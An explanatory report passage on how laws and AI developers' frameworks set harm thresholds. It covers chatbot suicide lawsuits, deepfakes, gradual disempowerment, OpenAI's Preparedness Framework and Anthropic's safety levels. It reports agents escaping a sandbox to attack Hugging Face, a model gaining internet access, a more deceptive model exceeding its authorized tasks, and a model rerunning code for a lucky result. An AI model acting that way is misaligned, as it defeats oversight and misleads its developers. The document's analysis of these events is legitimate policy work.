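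The best-known case is Raine v. OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. OpenAI replied that November that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*). Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend help many times and still give dangerous replies in between.

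That month, seven more plaintiffs asked to have one court handle their cases together with the Raines'. Five of the eight cases involve a death, and the other three involve people who say ChatGPT harmed them psychologically. Their lawyers blame the product's design, including its humanlike mannerisms, flattery that mirrors the user's emotions, and a memory that stores intimate details. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted the request and paused the cases, which by then numbered twelve. OpenAI had supported the request, while Adam's father had opposed it.

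Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. In August he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1 the proceeding had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

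One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said the chatbot's talk of philosophy had convinced his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone.

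Fifteen months after the Raines sued OpenAI, the two sides are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI maintains, strict product liability wouldn't apply, and the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence. In April, a judge refused to pause a separate federal case over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

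### Sexualized deepfakes

Sexualized deepfakes are realistic fake images that show people naked or in sexual situations, usually without their consent. Grok is the chatbot on the social network X. In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate doesn't separate images of real people who hadn't consented from the rest.

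Adding up the harm from these images wouldn't reach a catastrophe threshold, although adding up suicides might. The images rarely kill anyone, and humiliation, fear and damaged reputations aren't property damage, so three million images could add up to no deaths and very few dollars in losses. Unless a court treated psychological harm as serious injury, the harm would be missing from the total because the definition counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

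### Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment

Some researchers think small harms can together lead to catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. On the decisive view, catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

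Her argument relies on the connections between economic, political and military systems. A failure in one can spread to the others, and feedback can make it larger at each step. In her illustrative 2040 scenario, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and lost rights make each other worse.

A simple model shows how this differs from adding up harms. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience. Each disruption removes 2 units, and the society recovers 1 unit before the next. After 80 disruptions it has 20 units left, and a shock of 25, which it could have absorbed at the start, now causes collapse. You can't predict the collapse from the sum of the disruptions alone, because it also depends on how fast the society recovers. If it recovered 2 units each time, it would still have 100 units after 80 disruptions.

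In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower loss that might not involve a collapse. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and thinking. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend, and governments need taxpayers. If AI replaces most human labor, that dependence weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to push laws and public opinion toward further automation.

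In the milder version of this future, people remain comfortable and the economy grows quickly, but human choices direct less and less of it. This would not cross a harm threshold, since nobody dies and measured wealth goes up. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat technology as the main force in history and include only feedback that makes the risks worse. But people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, so a trend may slow down or reverse. In terms of the simple model, he thinks both accounts underestimate recovery.

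The chatbot lawsuits are some evidence for his view. Within about a year of the Raines' suit, dozens of plaintiffs and several states had sued OpenAI. But this opposition formed around identifiable deaths and grieving families. A gradual loss of influence produces no such victims, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that benefit to use their power against attempts to resist it.

Each account also has a weak point. Kasirzadeh leaves open how much damage would be critical, which makes the hypothesis hard to test before a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that people who stop being economically necessary also lose political influence. Retired people do no paid work, yet governments are very attentive to them because they vote. But governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes often represent their citizens poorly, though Norway is an exception.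 The main dispute is over which of these examples is the better guide to an economy run mostly by AI.

### Whether ordinary law sees the total

People who defend high thresholds reply that other laws already deal with small harms, and there is good evidence for this from the past year. A family can sue over one death, and a state can sue over misleading safety claims without counting victims. On October 14, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, mainly accusing it of making unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims.

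These laws work less well when a product slightly raises the risk of harm for many people. In a civil case, plaintiffs generally have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their loss. If chatbots raised the suicide rate by 1 percent, 720 of 72,720 suicides would be due to chatbots, so the chance that any particular death was one of them would be about 1 percent. On statistics alone, every family would lose. Families can still win with evidence from a particular conversation, which is why chat logs are so important in these cases.

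Families first have to obtain the logs. The Habib family waited three months without information while Lebanese investigators examined Mathias's devices, and other families may never look. The lawsuits therefore cover only part of the harm. Even if all 33 coordinated cases involved a death, which they don't, the total would be below 50. The plaintiffs' lawyers put the number of weekly ChatGPT users in the US at 67.7 million in August 2025. If OpenAI's 0.15 percent applies to them, about 100,000 Americans a week show signs of suicidal planning in their chats.

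The court may eventually learn more than any regulator. National Law Review expects the plaintiffs to demand OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and adversarial testing records. But courts often keep such material confidential, and a settlement could end the cases before the public sees it. For now, the best estimate of how many users are in distress comes from OpenAI, which published it voluntarily.

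### Three repairs

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or economic situation. According to the preamble, the harm can include "harms that may be accumulated over time". Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers persuasion risks that OpenAI stopped tracking under its safety framework in 2025.

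This wording would let a regulator treat months of conversation as one harm, with no minimum number of deaths. It less clearly covers small harms to many different people, since "over time" does not mean "across users". The phrase also appears only in the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own. A regulator would still have to prove a manipulative technique, and a chatbot that agrees too readily with a desperate person may do great damage without using one.

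California took a narrower approach with SB 243, its 2025 law on companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide that includes referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

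SB 243 also helps with the missing total. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. The reports will count referrals rather than deaths, and a company with a more sensitive detector will report more of them, so comparisons between companies could mislead. Still, the state would have a yearly count that doesn't depend on companies choosing to publish it.

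A rule for one type of product is weakest in how it defines that type. SB 243 exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. Mathias Habib first used a chatbot for schoolwork, and many people probably start the same way. A general assistant like ChatGPT seems to be covered because it isn't limited to the exempt uses, but a company could dispute that or design a product to fit the exemption.

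For deepfakes, the EU has banned the practice itself, so enforcers don't have to count victims or assign a monetary value to humiliation. The ban on AI "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on December 2, 2026, the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The difficult cases will probably involve general image tools, where enforcers have to judge whether the maker did enough to prevent misuse.

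A ban like this suits a practice with almost no legitimate use, but not conversations about suicide. Some people who confide in a chatbot may be getting help they wouldn't find elsewhere, and a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide could leave them worse off. That is a reason to regulate how chatbots respond, as SB 243 does, and to measure the results.

None of the three repairs would cover gradual disempowerment, which involves no manipulated user, no particular type of product and no single practice that a legislature could ban. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate how much influence people have already lost. Governments could use such a measure to track the trend, but they would still have to decide how much decline is too much.

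## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: which harms count as severe

AI companies also set their own thresholds, which can be much higher than a legislature's. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do when a model has one. The company published the framework in 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025.

### Severe harm and the five tests

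OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If that means at least 2,000 people or $200 billion, the threshold is about 40 times that of California's SB 53 for casualties and 200 times for damage. A cyberattack by AI agents that killed 500 people and caused $50 billion in damage could be a catastrophe under SB 53 but fall below OpenAI's threshold.

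Unlike SB 53, the definition doesn't say that the harm must come from a single incident, so on its own it could cover thousands of separate deaths. But OpenAI tracks a risk only if it passes five tests:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable way for frontier AI to cause severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible scenario reaches the definition above.
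4. Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools that existed without frontier AI, such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI sets capability thresholds for the three areas that met its criteria, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It studies five other areas, called Research Categories, without setting thresholds. Nuclear weapons are one of these, partly because nobody can fully study the risk without classified information. A danger can therefore lack a threshold because it is hard to measure, even if it could kill many people.

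The fourth test compares every model with the AI tools of 2021, so it counts the whole change since then. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the previous year's tools, every model might look like a small step, even as the steps added up to a large change.

### Why slow harms fail

If an AI product causes ten deaths a week, it kills 2,600 people in five years, which is enough to count as severe. But no single week's deaths would be enough, and the company could change or withdraw the product at any time. The harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable, so it fails the fifth test.

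A slow harm can still pass the fifth test if nobody could undo it. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI might be irremediable. A gradual loss of human influence over the economy might pass for the same reason, but it would probably fail the second test because nobody has a good way to measure it.

OpenAI says it uses the tests to choose which risks to prepare for in advance, and the fifth test makes sense for that purpose. A company can learn from a reversible harm and correct it, but it may not be able to do so with an engineered pandemic. The test's weakness is that people can fix only the harms they notice. A small rise in suicides caused by chatbots, for example, could go unnoticed for years even though a remedy was available.

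### High and Critical

Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model with Critical capability could open an unprecedented route to such harm.

| Category | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making one without human help |
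| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

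For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls during development, mainly to prevent theft or tampering. It requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, and only for the biological and cyber categories. A High cyber model also needs safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. For a Critical model, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It is supposed to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

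This left a gap for models below Critical that OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI had designated no model as Critical when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the rules for Critical models didn't apply to them. The 2025 framework had warned that a model with High cyber ability that could act alone for long periods might get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to control. But the framework made long-range autonomy only a Research Category, and it is debatable whether 1,200 agents in a test count as "large-scale internal deployment".

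The self-improvement threshold has a similar gap. OpenAI's example of Critical speed is a new generation of model every four weeks, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. A model that made research four times faster would lead to a new generation every five weeks, or about ten a year, without meeting the speed criterion. It might still meet the other criterion, which is being a superhuman research agent.

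OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. The standard for releasing a High model is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, calls this standard very vague and objects that OpenAI doesn't say how much assurance would be enough.

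### Persuasion and the case for a short list

Until April 2025, OpenAI also tracked persuasion. A model would cross the old Critical threshold, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would no longer test models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for example to swing an election.

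OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions from society as a whole. It said it would handle persuasion by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating influence operations, and supporting laws on labeling the origin of AI-generated content. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the change as part of a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet the criteria but didn't say which one it failed. The fifth criterion is a likely candidate, because propaganda usually works slowly and opponents can answer it.

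The general argument for tracking only a few risks is that a threshold with serious consequences should be hard to cross. Few people would want OpenAI to stop developing a model because it wrote good campaign leaflets. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, and every tracked risk adds tests to each release. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it addresses each risk according to the risk's impact and how much the company can affect it today. For example, it can do more to stop a model from designing a virus than to stop lies from spreading on someone else's social network.

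Thezvi accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but doesn't think that excuses OpenAI. He argues that the harm won't stay reversible as models improve, and that a model at the old Critical level could convince people it wasn't at that level. This is a strong objection to the fifth test, because people can't remedy a harm they have been persuaded not to see. It applies to models far more persuasive than ordinary propaganda, so it doesn't require OpenAI to hold back every model that writes well. But it is a good reason to make persuasion at least a Research Category, which would require little of OpenAI. Thezvi reports that OpenAI's o3 model recommended the same thing.

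Manipulation returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new laws in California and the EU, which lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among its risks. Its threshold is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework, which sets its High and Critical levels and does not list manipulation, would remain "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

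### Astra reaches Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, says OpenAI also paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet its new security standards.

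OpenAI had written that it expected to update the 2025 framework before any model reached Critical, but on August 18 it was still preparing the new version. That day it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI now stops any process that triggers a safety alert if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also reports that the extra monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

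It is also unclear who was applying the policy. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

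The threshold led OpenAI to slow down, tell the public why, and restrict the most dangerous features. But OpenAI also wrote the standard for Critical safeguards, judged whether it had met that standard, and released the model less than four weeks after first raising the possibility. In practice, Critical was a condition on release that the company could satisfy quickly, not a ban.

### A release stopped by alignment tests

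On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

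A capability threshold wouldn't explain this decision, since OpenAI had already released a Critical model. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was how it tended to use its abilities, which a test of maximum ability doesn't measure.

The 2025 framework considers deception only as one possible part of the argument that a model is safe. For each way a misaligned model could cause severe harm, OpenAI can rely on one or more of five claims, including that the model has shown little sign of deception and that human and AI oversight would catch it. A deceptive model could therefore pass if the oversight was good enough. A rule against releasing models that fail alignment tests would be stricter.

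### Safety cases instead of thresholds

On the same day, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on October 1.

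Ideally, these documents would be safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer makes a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each one. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

For the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, the main claim might have been that the agents couldn't reach the internet. OpenAI would have had to list every connection out of the sandbox, including the service that fetched software libraries, and show that each was secure. Reviewers could then have questioned whether that service was secure. They might still have missed the problem, because the flaw the agents exploited was previously unknown.

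The main advantage of a safety case over a capability threshold is that the developer needs evidence of safety before it can go ahead. Under a threshold, the strictest duties begin when someone has evidence that a model is dangerous, so an unclear test result may leave the model with weaker safeguards. A safety case can also be made well before release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training and fine-tuning as development.

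Safety cases still require thresholds. OpenAI would require safety cases only for "frontier" runs, so somebody must decide which runs qualify. Somebody must also decide how much risk is acceptable for a model to count as "acceptably safe". OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that the arguments can be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of AI ability brings new complications.

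### Which gaps the newer rules close

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. August's 30-minute rule still applies to the earlier step of deciding whether an alert is real.

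These rules close much of the gap in the framework's timing. Containment now applies while OpenAI is still training and studying a frontier model, before anyone has decided whether it is Critical. The review before staff use also covers models OpenAI never intends to sell. Alignment tests close part of another gap, because they can catch a model that behaves badly even when it is no more capable than its predecessor.

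Four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. They will work on site, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. This makes it harder for OpenAI to misjudge its own evidence, but the company still decides whether to release a model.

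The framework's rules do much less about slow harms. They cover models that escape, deceive people or help criminals, but a chatbot that does none of these could still harm many users a little at a time. OpenAI handles such harms through its other policies. The 2025 framework mentions those policies but sets no level of harm at which they would require the company to hold back a model.

### If a rival has weaker safeguards

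The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards in a tracked category if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of them. If a rival offers the same help freely and all 90 go there, OpenAI's safeguards prevent nothing and inconvenience honest security researchers. But if 20 of the 90 wouldn't switch, removing the safeguards would let 20 more people get help. OpenAI would have to estimate that number, and it doesn't say how large an increase in risk would be "meaningful". Several companies could each add an amount of risk that seemed too small to matter.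 The clause also brings back the moving baseline that the 2021 comparison was meant to avoid, this time for safeguards instead of capabilities.

OpenAI may soon have to decide whether to use it. The Center for AI Safety cites a UK government finding that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match Astra between January and April 2027. Developers of open models often release them with less testing and weaker safeguards, and users can remove those safeguards.

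On November 30, OpenAI proposed that all developers share a set of rules to deal with competition. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a series of thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before continuing. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and wants the first check to be whether people can still monitor the model. It hasn't proposed a number for the first threshold or said what evidence developers would need to pass the check.

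## Anthropic's safety levels: judging whether a model has crossed the line

Any developer that promises to act at a threshold has to decide what evidence shows whether a model has reached it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has worked on that problem since September 2023, when it published the first version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026, the policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to tie safeguards to dangerous abilities, and a model that reached a capability threshold had to move up a level.

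Each level combines a deployment standard, which limits what users can get out of a model, with a security standard, which protects the weights from theft. Under ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defends its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to hold up against sophisticated non-state attackers.

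The policy targets larger harms than state law does. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, Anthropic describes catastrophic risk as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards.) The legal figure of more than 50 deaths in one incident appears only in Anthropic's separate compliance framework.

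### Ruling out and showing

A rule-in test is a task so close to the real danger that only a model above the threshold could do it, so passing shows the model has crossed the threshold. A rule-out test is an easier task that any model above the threshold could do. Failing it shows the model is below the threshold, but passing it shows very little. For example, someone who can't find a car's brake pedal is not a competent driver, but many people who can find it still can't drive.

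If a model passes every rule-out test but no rule-in test, the results show neither that it is below the threshold nor that it has crossed it. Anthropic's policy treated such a model as if it had crossed, because the stronger safeguards applied unless the company had determined that the model was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI reasoned the same way when it said it couldn't rule out that Astra was at its Critical level.

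Good rule-in tests are rare. A convincing one for biological weapons would require someone to build a weapon with the model's help. Rule-out tests are much easier to write, but each generation of models passes more of them. Unless someone writes harder tests, more and more models can be neither ruled in nor ruled out.

### Claude Opus 4

Judging whether a model had crossed the line first mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

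For ASL-4, the higher of the two levels it had to consider, Anthropic ran a trial in which people used a model to write a virology protocol. Anthropic would rule out ASL-4 if the protocols averaged more than 1.8 critical failures each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports that people using Opus 4 averaged 8.4, well above that threshold.

It was less clear whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It showed more knowledge of these weapons than earlier models had. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for every earlier model, and did so again for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, but could not do so for Opus 4. But the threshold concerns weapons, and nobody knows how a better test score translates into the chance that a beginner would succeed in a laboratory.

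In its report on the decision, Anthropic cited the model's clearly better results than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key tests. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

So Anthropic switched on ASL-3 without having determined that Opus 4 needed it. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored conversations in real time and blocked a narrow class of help with weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of such a large file. Anthropic said the classifiers added moderate computing costs and would sometimes block legitimate questions. It also said that acting early let it test the protections before it needed them, and that it might remove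 them if further study showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

On May 14, eight days before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Before that, the policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and the timing alone doesn't show why Anthropic made it. But the change meant Opus 4 had to meet a lower security standard than it would have two weeks earlier.

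Further study did not settle the question. Eleven months later, in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic still found it "hard to be confident" whether a model passes this threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway. That is sensible when the precaution is cheap, but it works less well when the next level of safeguards is expensive or nobody has designed it yet.

### When the research tests stopped working

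Anthropic also had a threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. To rule out that a model had crossed it, the company gave models research tasks and compared their results with those of human experts. One task was to speed up a piece of code. Anthropic estimated that a 200-fold speedup would take an expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours.

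Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard software and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental setup. The same model was therefore below the 8-hour mark or well past the 40-hour mark, depending on the tools it used. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of its automated research tests, so they could no longer help rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

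The decision then rested mainly on a survey of staff, which Anthropic repeated two months later for Mythos Preview.

| | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it probably could, or had an even chance, after three months of better tooling | 3 | 4 |
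| Follow-up questions | To all five who answered yes | None |
| Result Anthropic relied on | 0 of 16 | The answers as given |

Some of the five who answered yes for Opus 4.6 gave other answers that didn't fit with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task. Anthropic followed up with all five and found that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do the job.

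Anthropic had good reason to follow up with the five who answered yes, but the card describes no similar check on the eleven who answered no, some of whom may also have misread the question. If mistakes are equally common in both groups, correcting only the yes answers lowers the yes count. In April Anthropic skipped the follow-up and wrote that it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had asked.

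The result also depends on which staff are surveyed. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people in general research and maintenance roles, whereas earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users. The new group reported smaller productivity gains, with a median of 100 percent. Heavy users know the model best, but their work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic had not set in advance how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold. All the respondents work for Anthropic, whose obligations depend on the answer.

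The survey is still better than nothing, since people who use a model every day notice things a benchmark misses. But 16 or 18 people are too few to base a decision on, and if a quarter of informed users think a model can do a junior colleague's job, the model may be able to, even if the majority disagree.

Anthropic described its position on Opus 4.6 as a "gray zone" and dealt with it as it had with Opus 4. Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models were acceptably low. Anthropic published that case anyway, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on the survey.

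### Mythos Preview and the factor of two

By April Anthropic had replaced the threshold. The new one applied to a model that could substitute for all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, through automation. (The survey still asked about entry-level staff.)

To check whether progress was accelerating, the company combined hundreds of benchmarks into one ability score for each model. It plotted its best models' scores by date and fitted one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one measures how much faster scores were rising. It ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three models marked the break. Few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, so its error bars were wide.

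A ratio above 2 would cross the threshold only if AI had caused the speedup, and Anthropic argued that it hadn't. Staff told interviewers that the gains came from human research done without much help from AI, although the company couldn't publish the details. The slope also reflects the models that helped build Mythos Preview, not what Mythos Preview will do for its successors. When the company checked several early reports that the model had made a major research contribution, it found the contributions were smaller than reported.

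Its remaining argument is about productivity. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI at all. A simple way to connect that with progress is

P = U^α

where U is the productivity multiplier, P is the resulting speedup in AI progress, and α measures how strongly progress depends on researchers' output when computing power stays the same. With U = 4, progress doubles if α is 0.5 or more. Anthropic said that doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than it had seen, or about 40-fold. In this formula that implies an α of about 0.19, and a speedup from Mythos Preview of only about 1.3.

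The card doesn't publish the company's value for α, so outsiders can't check the step that matters most. Self-reported productivity is also unreliable, since people are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken them without the model.

Anthropic gave most weight to its own experience. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes these determinations, judged that the model didn't seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. The card describes a session in which the model made a series of factual errors in a technical tutorial and kept making them after the user asked it to check its facts. In another session, it reran identical code in about 160 extra experiments to get a lucky measurement. A model with such weaknesses could still speed up research a great deal. Anthropic said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

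By the autumn, the estimates had moved to the edge of the threshold. Anthropic's public report in August put the speedup from AI at less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup above two plausible. The evaluator METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

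No measurement of this kind can separate 1.97 from 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have little evidence for choosing between METR's judgment and Anthropic's.

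In September, Anthropic reported that its measures for Claude Opus 5.5 showed no sustained doubling attributable to AI, and in November it again decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though that is only one of the threshold's two conditions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejected Anthropic's decision because METR had just estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times.

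Part of this dispute is about what to count. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized METR's result as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company can also speed up by hiring people and buying chips, but Anthropic's threshold excludes those gains. The exclusion makes sense because Anthropic is watching for AI that speeds up its own development. It also makes the threshold much harder to measure, since nobody can observe the same company without AI.

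### Models that suspect a test

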